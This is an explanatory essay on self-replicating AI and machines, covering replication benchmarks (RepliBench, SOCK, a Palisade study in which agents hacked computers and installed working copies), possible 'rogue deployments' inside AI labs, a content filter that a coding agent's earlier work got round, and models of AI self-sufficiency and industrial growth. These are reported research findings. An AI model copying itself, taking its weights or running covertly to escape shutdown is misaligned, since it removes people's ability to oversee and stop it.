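*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts a replica as complete only if an agent, without human supervision, has set up another machine with its weights, its application code and the software environment they run in. To run, the replica also needs chips and electricity.

| What a running copy needs | Who supplies it |
|---|---|
| Weights | The program, if it can reach its own file |
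| Code that turns the model's output into actions | The program |
| Operating system and other supporting software | Usually the host, though the program can install what is missing |
| Chips | The host |
| Electricity, cooling and repairs | The host |

An agent may not be able to copy even its own weights. Hintze points out in *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) that a language model cannot normally read its own weights, though an agent with access to the disk that holds them could copy the file. The weights of the strongest commercial models stay on their companies' servers, and customers use the models over the internet, so an agent that runs on one would have to steal its own weights first. Agents that run on open-weight models don't have this obstacle, because anyone can download the weights.

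Hintze compares self-copying language models to viruses because the host supplies so much. A change to the weights reappears in every later copy, but a fault in the computer does not. Doubrovinski's test requires this pattern of inheritance, but the program has copied only its description and found a machine that somebody else built.

### Rent in place of energy

A model with 27 billion weights, at two bytes each, fills 54 gigabytes. Copying it at one gigabyte a second takes less than a minute. Running the copy is more expensive. By Hintze's figures, renting one H200, a data-centre processor with enough memory for a model of this size, costs $50 to $100 a day.

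The formula for a physical copier's energy budget, E/(P − R), also works for money if P is what a copy earns, R is its rent, and E is what it must pay to start another copy. If a copy earns $120 a day, pays $80 a day in rent and needs $2,400 in advance for the next machine, it can start a new copy every 60 days. If its earnings fall to $90 a day, the wait is 240 days, and if they fall below $80, it eventually loses its machine. A copy running on someone else's computer without permission pays no rent, but it lasts only until somebody notices it.

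The largest models need many such processors for each copy. Hintze thinks this would make it easy to detect a current large model spreading covertly, though better hardware and algorithms may change that.

### Tests of the separate stages

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has a benchmark called RepliBench that breaks self-copying into stages. Its 20 evaluations include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing time from a cloud provider. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of them, which cover obtaining weights, obtaining computers, installing a copy on them and keeping it there. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

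The results behind these averages varied by stage. The five best models of late 2025 did well at obtaining money and computers, but struggled to install a copy and keep their access to the machine. A real attempt would have to complete every stage in sequence. If there were four independent stages and each succeeded 60% of the time, the whole attempt would succeed only 13% of the time. At 90% per stage, it would succeed 66% of the time, so moderate progress on the weak stages could greatly increase the overall success rate.

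The UK AI Security Institute stresses that its tasks are simplified and that a real agent would also have to avoid detection. It had no evidence of any model trying to copy itself spontaneously. It judged the models of 2025 unlikely to succeed in real conditions, but much stronger models have appeared since then, so that judgement may no longer hold.

Another benchmark, *SOCK* (2025), tested eight leading models in a controlled environment. The models succeeded in 26 of the 40 model-task pairings, or 65%. The tasks differ from those in RepliBench, so the similar success rates do not confirm each other. A high score on either benchmark means that a model can do much of the work when someone sets it the task.

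*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Palisade Research, 2026) went further by testing the stages as one sequence. In a test environment, an agent broke into a computer and set up a working copy of itself there, and the copy then did the same on another computer. This is the kind of result the NASA team's Fertility Test requires, because the offspring also reproduced.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the study's highest success rate, at 81% of attempts, compared with 6% for Opus 4 and 0% for GPT-5 in the previous generation. Opus 4.6 was installing an open-weight model rather than itself, so the 81% measures its skill at breaking in and installing a model, but not at stealing its own well-guarded weights. Two open-weight models, which had their own weights to copy, succeeded in 19% and 33% of attempts. The higher rate belonged to the smaller model, which ran on a single processor.

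None of these results shows that a population of copies could sustain itself. To do that, the copies would have to keep paying for their machines or finding new ones while people tried to shut them down.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes two tests that help show whether an agent would copy itself without being asked. In one, the agent has the ordinary job of keeping a service running as demand changes. In the other, an automated process keeps shutting down parts of the service to reclaim resources. Both give the agent a practical reason to make copies, which is a more realistic trigger than a direct order.

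An agent inside an AI company faces the fewest obstacles to copying itself, because the weights and the processors are already there. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied the strongest internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the first half of 2026. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), agents at these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge. Such a group would not have to pay for processors, but it would depend on the company, which could switch it off.

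### How developers and governments treat self-copying

Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, had a threshold for autonomous replication. In 2024 the company replaced it with a checkpoint for autonomous abilities in general. Reaching the checkpoint leads to further testing but does not automatically require stronger safeguards. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a long section on misaligned models in high-stakes settings and updates the company's threshold for the automation of AI research.

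OpenAI has also given priority to other abilities. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Self-copying is not a separate category, though it draws on skills in the last two. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) rated the company's three new models "High", a rating that calls for extra safeguards, in the first two categories but not in self-improvement.

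A model that could automate AI research could probably also install a copy of itself, so a threshold for automated AI research would catch the most capable self-copiers but miss weaker ones. The open-weight model that succeeded in a third of Palisade's attempts is far from able to automate AI research, and its developer can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

Content filters can also be inconsistent. When Hintze asked Claude Opus 5.5 directly for a program that would train a self-copying language model, the provider's filter blocked the request. The same model, working as a coding agent, had already written such programs for the study.

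The British government treats self-copying as something to measure. A recital in the European Union's AI Act of 2024 lists possible risks of general-purpose models, including that they might copy themselves or train other models. Recitals are explanatory passages that precede the Act's binding articles. The articles require developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but they do not specifically prohibit self-copying.

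### Building a successor

AI systems also help build new systems that are not copies of themselves. They write most of the code at the leading laboratories and do part of the research for the next model. If each model helps build a better one, the models resemble von Neumann's line of machines that build machines more complex than themselves.

A copied weight file has the same abilities and aims as the original, but a successor trained from scratch inherits none of its parent's weights. The parent influences it only through the code, data and grading that the parent contributed. People still choose what to train, pay for the computers and decide whether to release the result.

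A successor built this way may not share its parent's aims. A model trying to pass on its aims would face the same problem as its developers, who do not yet have a reliable way to give a trained system the aims they intend. It would therefore have a reason to copy its own weights rather than build a better system.

Hintze measured how much knowledge passes on when the parent is the only teacher. The parent was Qwen3-0.6B, a small model with 600 million weights, which Hintze had trained to write out a short program. The program works as follows:

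1. It collects a large sample of text from the parent.
2. It sets up a new network of the same design with random weights.
3. It trains the new network to predict text as the parent does, and also to write out the program itself.

The child could reproduce the program almost perfectly after training on about two billion tokens (short pieces of text), which took two days on one H200 GPU. But its knowledge was much poorer than its parent's, and its scores on a set of benchmarks were only about a third as far above chance. It retained a larger share of the facts its parent was most confident about than of other facts. Hintze expects each further generation to lose more knowledge.

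The experiment trained the child on only about 2 billion tokens, whereas Qwen's developers had trained the original on about 36 trillion. But Hintze estimates that even 100 billion tokens would leave the child less capable than its parent. This method therefore passes on the instructions for reproducing much better than the abilities that make the model useful. Laboratories avoid the problem by adding fresh data and testing each new model on tasks the old one could not do.

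*Dalek* (Xie, 2026) proposes agent software that would make inheritance explicit by passing a text description to each offspring, following von Neumann's plan. A language model writes new parts, a compiler checks them, and the host supplies execution, storage and networking. Dalek is best treated as a design, because its demonstrations with live models are single runs in which the goals and the diagnoses of faults came from outside the system.

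### How much of the work AI does

The best measurement of AI's part in building its successors comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They tracked the company's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number, and compared its growth before and after October 2025.

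Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a central estimate of 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

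According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain it. If that share applies to the central estimate, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the baseline.

If AI did some tasks instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, a pace of 1.7 would mean that AI had taken over tasks that used to take about 40% of the working time. Real research isn't so neatly divided, since AI also speeds up the tasks people still do, and experiments still have to wait for computers. But the calculation shows why a laboratory can get most of its code from AI without becoming several times faster.

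Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it may be a poor guide to how well AI programs choose research directions or judge unclear results. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning.

Anthropic's conclusions were more cautious. In September, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 placed the model well below the company's human researchers and engineers. Three weeks later, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that AI had not caused a sustained doubling of the pace of development. This is compatible with METR's central estimate, because 1.7 is less than 2, but the same calculation gives about 2.4 at the top of METR's confidence interval.

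Whether Anthropic has reached its own early-warning threshold is therefore disputed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) cites METR's estimate and objects to Anthropic's decision in November that its newest model had not crossed the threshold for automated research. The objection has some merit, because an early warning is of little use if it is given only once the evidence is certain, and the estimates are already close to a doubling.

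METR (2026) tested an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 in September and found a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

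## Whether AI and robots could sustain themselves without people

A program that copies itself still needs chips, electricity and repairs, which today are supplied by an industry that depends on human workers. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, proposed a milestone for AI that no longer needs people. Her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, defines a "self-sufficient AI population" as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots that support them, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

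An AI that knows how to run a power station doesn't meet this definition if people still run the power stations. Cotra considers this a strength because she wants a milestone that exposes disagreement about how soon companies will automate the chain once AI can run it. She expects them to do so within a couple of years. She also expects a period when robots do most of the work and nobody can tell how replaceable the last few workers are.

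Whether AI could sustain itself without people affects whether it could cause human extinction. AI Impacts, a research group, argues that an AI that killed everyone while it still depended on the grid and on chip makers would probably destroy itself too. It could practise every step of sustaining itself in advance, but people would notice it making its own chips more easily than they would notice bad aims. This dependence gives only limited protection because, as Cotra points out, AI systems might take control of the world while still relying on people for physical work.

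### From quartz to a running copy

A population of AIs could grow for a while without new hardware, by making its software more efficient so that more copies fit on the same chips. After that, it would need more chips and everything that goes into making and running them.

| Step | Who does it in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mining quartz and refining it into silicon | Mining and chemical companies. Much of the purest quartz, for the crucibles that hold molten silicon, comes from Spruce Pine, North Carolina |
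| Growing silicon crystals and slicing them into wafers | A few specialist firms, led by Shin-Etsu and Sumco in Japan |
| Building the lithography machines that print the finest circuits | ASML in the Netherlands, the only maker, with mirrors from Zeiss in Germany |
| Making the chips | For the leading AI processors, mostly TSMC in Taiwan. Machines carry and process the wafers, and engineers tune and repair the machines |
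| Putting up data centres and factories | Construction crews |
| Generating and delivering power | Power-plant operators, line workers and turbine makers |
| Building robots | Factories where people and machines share the work |
| Making spare parts for all of these | Many thousands of suppliers |

The steps also depend on one another. Lithography machines contain chips, mines need trucks, and everything needs power, so self-sufficient AI requires closure across a large part of the world's industry.

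Machines already do most of the physical work in several of these steps, but the steps still depend on people. A combine harvester, for example, lets a farmer harvest much more, but it still needs the farmer to run it. In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra observes that removing the people from any major sector has always cut its output to zero.

If everyone died tomorrow, the power would fail long before the chips did. Even with reliable power, the chips would need replacing, since AI Impacts estimates that an AI processor lasts only five to seven years. At that rate, a population of AIs running on a million processors would need about 170,000 new ones a year to stay the same size. An AI that had to learn chip-making after people were gone would have to do it before its existing chips wore out.

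### Cotra and Lee on robot bodies

In June 2026 the magazine Asterisk published *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and self-driving cars. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee thinks the chance of it within 20 years is below 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

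They disagree first about what holds robots back. Lee thinks it is largely their bodies, above all their hands. Dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right force, which a human hand judges with a great many touch sensors. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has argued that engineers do not yet have sensors that can record the signals a robot would need to learn this. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, mentioned the common reply that robots could make up for poor touch with other senses, as self-driving cars use lidar and radar to make up for cameras that are worse than human eyes.

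Cotra thinks the larger problem is the robots' "brains". If she is right, better AI would make existing robots useful. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives the best evidence for this. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the 1940s, and amputees farm and weld with a split hook that has no sense of touch. Crude hands can therefore do skilled work when they are controlled well. These examples don't show that such hands can do every job in the chain, or do it fast enough.

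Lee also worries about upkeep. A prototype robot may cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. He cites Starship's sidewalk delivery robots, which are little more than boxes on wheels. They seemed ready to spread everywhere when he saw them six years earlier, but they still aren't widespread.

How much breakdowns matter depends on what they cost to fix. Suppose a $30,000 robot works around the clock and does $30 worth of labour an hour, or about $5,000 a week. If its elbow motor fails every week, and another robot can fit a new $500 motor in two hours, the robot still earns more than $4,000 a week after repairs. If it has to be scrapped after a week, it loses about $25,000. Lee's example is a robot that has to go back to the factory every week, which is closer to the expensive case. He accepts that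 an AI needing only a thousand bodies could keep replacing robots that fail weekly, but his objection is about supporting millions.

### Knowledge, odd jobs and other routes

Robots physically capable of the work would still need to know how to do it. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, it could take the rest of humanity decades to restart the world's chip factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things about particular machines that nobody has written down.

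Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this work while the experts are still there, because chips are scarce and automating their production would be profitable. Cotra adds that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out the rest from textbooks, doing the job badly at first and improving by trial and error. Lee doubts that automation would bring chip factories large gains, since they have probably automated the routine tasks already and keep people for the remaining problems.

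Cotra's first answer is much stronger than her second. If trial and error took even ten years, most of the AI's chips would have worn out by then, so the AI would need most of the knowledge in advance. Companies have a good reason to give it that knowledge for chip-making but, as Collier pointed out, less reason to do so for the thousands of small suppliers further up the chain. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do those suppliers' work, in the way that language models learned many kinds of office work at once.

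The small suppliers are part of a wider problem that Lee raises: the remaining work is scattered. Someone has to climb a pole to replace a cable, crawl under a floor to connect one, or be on hand at a particular mine in Chile. Robots might do 99% of each job, but every site would still need a person for the last 1%. Lee expects most companies to settle for this, because a fixed machine with a person to bring it parts is cheaper than a humanoid that can do both. He would therefore watch the number of humanoids in ordinary jobs, while Cotra would watch how much of the chain robots of any kind have taken over.

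Robots may also be the wrong technology, since engineers can't make steel and plastic heal the way a cut finger does. Lee compares the problem to building an aircraft that can land on a branch like a bird. Cotra thinks very capable AI might skip humanoids and instead direct laboratory work on tiny, partly biological machines that reproduce themselves. Lee does not rule this out, but expects it to take decades. Nobody has seen research done by systems far more intelligent than people, so there is little evidence on either side, and the possibility of such machines only weakly supports a ten-year forecast.

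### How many people the machines still need

Cotra also proposes weaker milestones, based on how many people an AI population needs and how skilled they must be. She guesses that tens of millions of people are needed today. In one of her scenarios, most of the work is automated, and a few thousand unskilled people wearing cameras and earpieces do the rest as AI directs them.

Lee agrees that AI could direct people in this way a decade or more before robots could replace them. But he thinks it would take far more than thousands of people, perhaps tens of millions, because the remaining jobs are so scattered. Neither has data. Cotra would like someone to map the whole chain, count the people in it and track the number over time. The count would be useful well before it reached zero, because an AI that needed only a few hundred people might be able to coerce or recruit them.

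Her later post adds three milestones, which she applies to the whole business of producing AI systems:

- Adequacy: without people, the machines could still produce something, however slowly.
- Parity: losing the machines would hurt output more than losing the people.
- Supremacy: output would rise if the people left.

Self-sufficiency requires only adequacy, provided that the machines produce at least as much as wears out. An industry at parity could still produce less than that. For example, if losing the machines would cut output by 95% and losing the people would cut it by 90%, the machines alone would produce 10% of the original output, which might be too little to replace what wears out.

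### What the robot factories of 2026 do

UBTECH, a Chinese robot maker, opened a factory in Liuzhou in September 2026 where it says robots build robots. The factory is designed to make 10,000 industrial humanoids a year, at a rate of one every ten minutes. At that rate, 10,000 robots would take about 1,670 hours, or roughly one shift a day over the year.

Robots do a modest share of the work at UBTECH's humanoid robot factory. *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes the company's Cruzr robots unloading, stacking and moving materials, while final assembly uses robotic arms, driverless vehicles, rotating tables and power-assisted manipulators. *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes as "Robots Making Robots" Takes Shape* (Gasgoo, 2026) adds that the robots work alongside human staff. It also reports that UBTECH sold 921 full-size humanoids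 in the first half of the year, so the 10,000-unit figure is well above recent sales. According to MERICS's *UBTech*, the company said in January that its Walker S2 humanoids were at most half as efficient as human workers.

XPENG, a Chinese carmaker, has automated more of the assembly. Its humanoid, IRON, walked off a new production line in September. Xinhua's *XPeng starts humanoid robot production line, targets mass production by year-end* (2026) reports that, according to the company, more than 80% of core manufacturing processes are automated. XPENG has since postponed mass production to January 2027. Gasgoo's *XPENG IRON Production Set for January 2027, Official Debut Slated for Q2* (2026) reports that nearly 10,000 people from the car division are supporting the robot's development, and that its hands are still at an early stage. IRON will start as a shop and tour guide, so it will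 not initially build other IRONs.

Tesla was making several hundred Optimus humanoids a week by September (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*). The hands were breaking, suppliers couldn't keep up, and the AI could not apply what it had learned to new tasks. In October the company gave no output figure and postponed customer deliveries to late 2027. Elon Musk said a target of 20,000 a week was at least a year away (Yi Yuqin, 2026, *Optimus Starts Production, but Musk Cools Expectations for Humanoid Robots*, Huxiu). Optimus has about 10,000 parts, so the slowest supplier limits how fast Tesla can build it.

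| Step in making a humanoid | Who or what does it |
|---|---|
| Moving materials | Humanoids, driverless vehicles and people at Liuzhou |
| Final assembly | Mostly machines at XPENG, and a mixture of machines and people elsewhere |
| Wiring electronics and fixing robots into test rigs | People, at a plant in Foshan that opened in March 2026, according to Xpert.Digital, an industry blog |
| Making chips, gears, sensors and other components | Largely outside suppliers |
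| Building the factory and repairing its machines | Mainly people |

Assembly is a small part of the labour needed to make a robot. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, cite an American humanoid factory that plans to have 500 staff and a target of 10,000 robots a year. If it met that target, each robot would take about 100 hours of work. A humanoid half as fast as a person, working 8,000 hours a year, could then assemble 40 robots in that year. If assembly were the only constraint, the robot population could double in under two weeks, but the parts, and the mines and factories needed to make them, take much longer.

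These factories provide some evidence for both Cotra's and Lee's views. Tesla has had both the broken robot hands that Lee expects and the trouble with new tasks that Cotra expects. The factories provide little evidence about tacit knowledge or scattered jobs, because they don't include the steps where those difficulties arise.

### A model of doubling time

Self-sufficient AI could in principle persist without growing much, but several researchers expect an automated industry to grow very fast. The simplest model has three quantities: the output that each dollar of machinery produces in a year, a, after paying for materials and energy; the share of that output reinvested in new machinery, s; and the fraction of machinery that wears out each year, d. The growth rate is then:

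g = s × a − d

An industry that grows continuously at a rate g per year doubles in 0.693/g years, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. Suppose that each year, machinery worth $100 billion produces $60 billion of output, and $10 billion of the machinery wears out. If all the output goes into new machinery, g = 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, and the industry doubles in about 1.4 years.

| Yearly output per dollar of machinery | Share reinvested | Yearly wear | Doubling time |
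|---|---|---|---|
| $0.60 | 100% | 10% | 1.4 years |
| $0.60 | 50% | 10% | 3.5 years |
| $0.60 | 50% | 20% | 6.9 years |
| $0.30 | 100% | 10% | 3.5 years |
| $0.30 | 50% | 10% | 13.9 years |

Halving the reinvested share of output more than doubles the time the machines take to double in number, because some of that share must first go to replacing worn-out machines. Growth therefore depends heavily on durability, so Lee's complaint about robots that keep breaking is also an objection to fast growth.

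Today's economies can't grow like this even if they reinvest everything. A second factory adds little if nobody can work in it, so *a* falls as machinery accumulates. Robots would remove that limit, since the economy could then manufacture its workers along with its machines.

### Published estimates

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, has made the most detailed calculation, in a series called *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He replaces the single a and d with American government tables that record what each of 398 industries buys from the others, what equipment it needs, and how fast that equipment wears out. Von Neumann showed how to find the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow, with every industry expanding at the same rate. Each industry's output must cover supplies for the other industries, replacements for worn-out equipment, and new equipment.

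Binder assumes that AI and robots can do all the work, using present-day production methods. His main case has factories running day and night with realistic stops for maintenance:

| What the model includes | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.8 years |
| Plus the cost of robots and computing | 0.9 years |
| Plus costlier mining and a move away from fossil fuels | 1.0 year |
| Plus delays in building and installing things | 1.2 years |
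| Plus consumption by people | 2.2 years |

The cost of robots has surprisingly little effect on the doubling time. Binder assumes $30,000 for a humanoid that can do a person's job, although humanoids cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars when he wrote. Making both robots and computing ten times as expensive lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years if factories keep today's working hours. Robots as slow as UBTECH's would therefore not invalidate the result by themselves. However, the result would not hold if robots could not do some of the jobs at all, because the model assumes they can do all of them.

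In his shorter article, Binder gives a doubling time of 20 months if the economy reinvests half its output. That is shorter than the simple formula suggests, since he appears to count as output only what is left after replacing worn-out machines.

These speeds assume an economy already arranged for growth, with machinery making up 17% of output instead of the present 1%. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* starts from the American economy as it is and keeps people's consumption from falling. With plausible delays, energy output doubles in about four years and doubles again in about two more. The modeled economy has more than 20 million robots by around the fourth year.

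Before Binder, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar arrived at a figure of about a year in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), written for the research group Forethought. They expect output growth to come first from people directed by AI, then from robot factories that build more robot factories, and finally from manufacturing at the scale of atoms. In a later podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for doubling times as short as a week. That would require quite different technology. A solar-powered industry that doubled every week would need an energy payback time of about ten days, instead of about a year.

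Denain and Rivière look at robot production instead, and assume that people still run the factories. They estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and had been doubling production every six months. They distrust that trend because the numbers are tiny and most buyers wanted robots for research or publicity. Denain and Rivière think that if robots become useful enough at the end of 2027 to cause a rush of demand, production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million is plausible.

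Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about how soon there will be a robot good enough to mass-produce, and whether it could do the last few jobs. They do not differ much on how fast factories can multiply. Lee allows 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots. If production doubled every year from its 2025 level, the total would pass 100 million in 2037, which is within his range and only slightly later than Cotra's forecast.

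### Bottlenecks

The supply of precision gears is the first limit on how many humanoid robots can be built. Each robot needs 20 to 40 reducers, gear units that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. Denain and Rivière calculate that if robot makers got all the reducers the world now produces, they could build about 500,000 humanoids a year. More dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers per robot. But factories can make reducers without clean rooms, and Denain and Rivière think output could grow 10 to 30 times by 2030 if demand is strong.

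Chips are harder to scale up. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that doubling the output of advanced chips every year might be the main obstacle, because the industry is complex and its equipment has long lead times. Binder replied that chips need only a small share of the economy's machinery, so the economy could build extra capacity early, but he said he had not investigated the question in detail. His reply is reasonable for an economy that can already make lithography machines in quantity, but weaker for the first few doublings, when the machines have only one maker. Tables of what industries buy record what a machine costs, but not how few people know how to build it. If AI could run on simpler chips, production would be easier to scale up.

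Energy and raw materials slow growth in the model but don't stop it. Binder estimates that a fourfold expansion would largely exhaust the world's oil. An economy powered by solar panels with four hours of battery storage would double in about 1.5 years instead of 0.9, not counting other delays. A reader pointed out that four hours is not nearly enough for reliable power, and Binder agreed. Metals matter less, because mining is such a small part of the economy that even large increases in its costs have little effect.

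Construction time also slows growth. A large factory can be built in six to nine months in China, but usually takes two years or more in the West. If all new structures came into use two years late, Binder's growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.49, and the doubling time would rise from about 10 months to 17.

The economists Jones and Tonetti raise a more general difficulty called weak links. If making a product requires every one of a set of tasks, the tasks that machines cannot do limit output, however cheap the others become. Binder accepts this logic but thinks production could still grow a lot before reaching the limit. If people had to do one task in twenty, those freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. He expects that somebody would have automated the last task by then.

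This reply assumes that the freed workers can learn the remaining task and get to where it is done, which is doubtful because the jobs Lee describes are scattered. Even if they can, the reply only answers an objection to growth and doesn't show that the industry could sustain itself without people. An industry that needed people for one task in twenty might grow twentyfold in a few years, but it would still stop if those people died.

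## What evolution by selection requires, and how a designer could prevent it

If machines copied themselves for many generations, they would sometimes make errors, and an error might help the altered machines multiply. Their descendants could then depart from what the designers intended. This is evolution by natural selection, which requires more than copying and errors.

### Lewontin's three conditions

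In 1970 the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions that a population must meet to evolve in this way:

- Variation: its members differ from one another.
- Inheritance: offspring tend to resemble their parents in these differences.
- Differences in reproduction: some variants leave more offspring than others because of how they differ.

In a population of self-copying robots, an error might give one robot a longer arm, so that it collects parts faster. Selection can spread the long arm only if all three conditions hold. If every robot is an exact copy, selection has no differences to act on. Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?* gives most computer viruses as an example, since they spread but do not mutate. If the arm is longer because an accident stretched it, the robot's offspring will have ordinary arms, because the robot builds them from its description.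 And if all the robots spend most of the year waiting for the same shipment of vitamin parts, a faster arm gives no advantage, and long arms become more or less common only by chance.

Suppose all three conditions hold, and ordinary robots double in number each year while long-armed robots triple. If there are 100 of each at the start, after one year there are 200 ordinary robots and 300 long-armed ones, so the long-armed share rises from 50% to 60%. After ten years it is about 98%.

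The average growth factor also rises in the first year, from 2.5 to 2.6. Ronald Fisher proved in 1930 that, without mutation, this increase equals the variance in growth factors divided by their average, which here is 0.25/2.5 = 0.1. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) derives Fisher's result from a more general formula, the Price equation, which has a second term for the average difference between parents and their offspring. If copying errors lower the offspring's growth factor by 0.15 on average, the population's average falls to 2.45, even though selection still adds 0.1.

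### Limited and unlimited heredity

Selection soon runs out of variants to act on if only a few can be inherited. The biologists Eörs Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith call this limited heredity. Heredity is unlimited when far more variants are possible than there could ever be individuals. *A New Replicator* distinguishes the two by comparing the number of possible types with the number of individuals in the population.

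Penrose's simplest blocks have limited heredity, because a pair can only be AB or BA. Once both exist, selection can favour one over the other but cannot produce anything new. Von Neumann's tape has unlimited heredity. Even 300 bits allow about 10^90 different descriptions, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Whether heredity is limited or unlimited depends on the size of the population as well as the length of the description. Twenty bits allow about a million variants, so heredity is limited in a population of ten million robots and unlimited in a population of a thousand. Unlimited heredity does not by itself guarantee evolution by selection, since almost all of those 10^90 descriptions would specify machines that don't work.

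### What counts as a reproducer

Biologists and philosophers disagree about what does the reproducing. *The relativity of Darwinian populations and the ecology of endosymbiosis* describes two research programmes. In the first, from Richard Dawkins and David Hull, evolution needs "replicators", such as genes, which pass on their structure intact, and "vehicles" or "interactors", such as bodies, whose success determines which replicators become common. Von Neumann's machine fits this scheme well, with the tape as the replicator and the constructor, copier and controller as its vehicle.

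The second programme follows Lewontin and requires only individuals that vary and reproduce, whether or not they contain anything like a gene, so it needs an account of reproduction. The philosopher James Griesemer proposed that a reproducer must pass some of its own material to its offspring, and that the offspring must be able to develop until it can reproduce. A dividing cell meets both conditions, and so do Penrose's columns, since each new pair keeps one column from the old pair. Von Neumann's robot doesn't pass on its own material, because every part of its offspring comes from the stockroom, and neither does an AI program that sends a copy of its weights to another computer.

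Peter Godfrey-Smith, another philosopher, dropped the requirement of shared material and classified reproducers by where their machinery is:

- Simple reproducers, such as bacteria, use their own.
- Collective reproducers, such as animals, consist of parts that can themselves reproduce.
- Scaffolded reproducers, such as viruses, rely on machinery outside them.

In Godfrey-Smith's terms, a lunar factory with complete closure would be a simple reproducer, and a self-copying AI program is a scaffolded reproducer. His account distinguishes reproducers by where their copying machinery is, which matters a great deal to anyone who wants to stop the copying. This makes it more useful for artificial systems than an account based on shared material, since whether parent and offspring share material does not affect whether a population meets Lewontin's conditions.

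### The error threshold

Selection needs some copying errors, but too many destroy what it has preserved. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out where the limit lies. A simple version of the argument goes as follows:

1. A description has L symbols, and each is miscopied with probability u. The chance that a whole copy is perfect is (1 − u)^L, which is close to e^(−uL) when u is small.
2. A machine with the perfect description leaves s times as many offspring as a machine with an altered one.
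3. Only some of those offspring are perfect. For every offspring of an altered machine, a perfect machine leaves s × e^(−uL) perfect ones.
4. The perfect description survives only if this number is greater than 1. Taking logarithms gives the threshold:

L < ln(s)/u

If one symbol in a thousand is copied incorrectly (u = 0.001) and the perfect description has a tenfold advantage (s = 10), the longest description that selection can maintain is ln(s)/u = 2.303/0.001, or about 2,300 symbols.

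| Length in symbols | Chance of a perfect copy | Perfect offspring, relative to the total from an altered machine | Eventual share of perfect descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37% | 3.7 | 30% |
| 2,000 | 14% | 1.35 | 4% |
| 2,300 | 10% | 1.0 | Almost none |
| 2,500 | 8% | 0.8 | None |

Even well below the threshold, most machines have at least one error. Above it, the perfect description disappears, even though it is ten times better than the competing descriptions.

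The maximum length depends much more on copying accuracy than on the advantage s. Raising s from 10 to 100 only doubles it, while making copying a hundred times more accurate increases it a hundredfold. Boudry and Friederich give the raw error rate of DNA copying as about 1 in 100,000. With a tenfold advantage, that would support about 230,000 symbols, far fewer than the 4.6 million in the bacterium *E. coli*. Proofreading and repair reduce the error rate in animal and plant cells to 1 in 10 billion or less, which raises the limit to at least 23 billion symbols. With the same advantage, the 272-billion-bit description of NASA's lunar seed would need an error rate below about 1 in 118 billion if every bit mattered.

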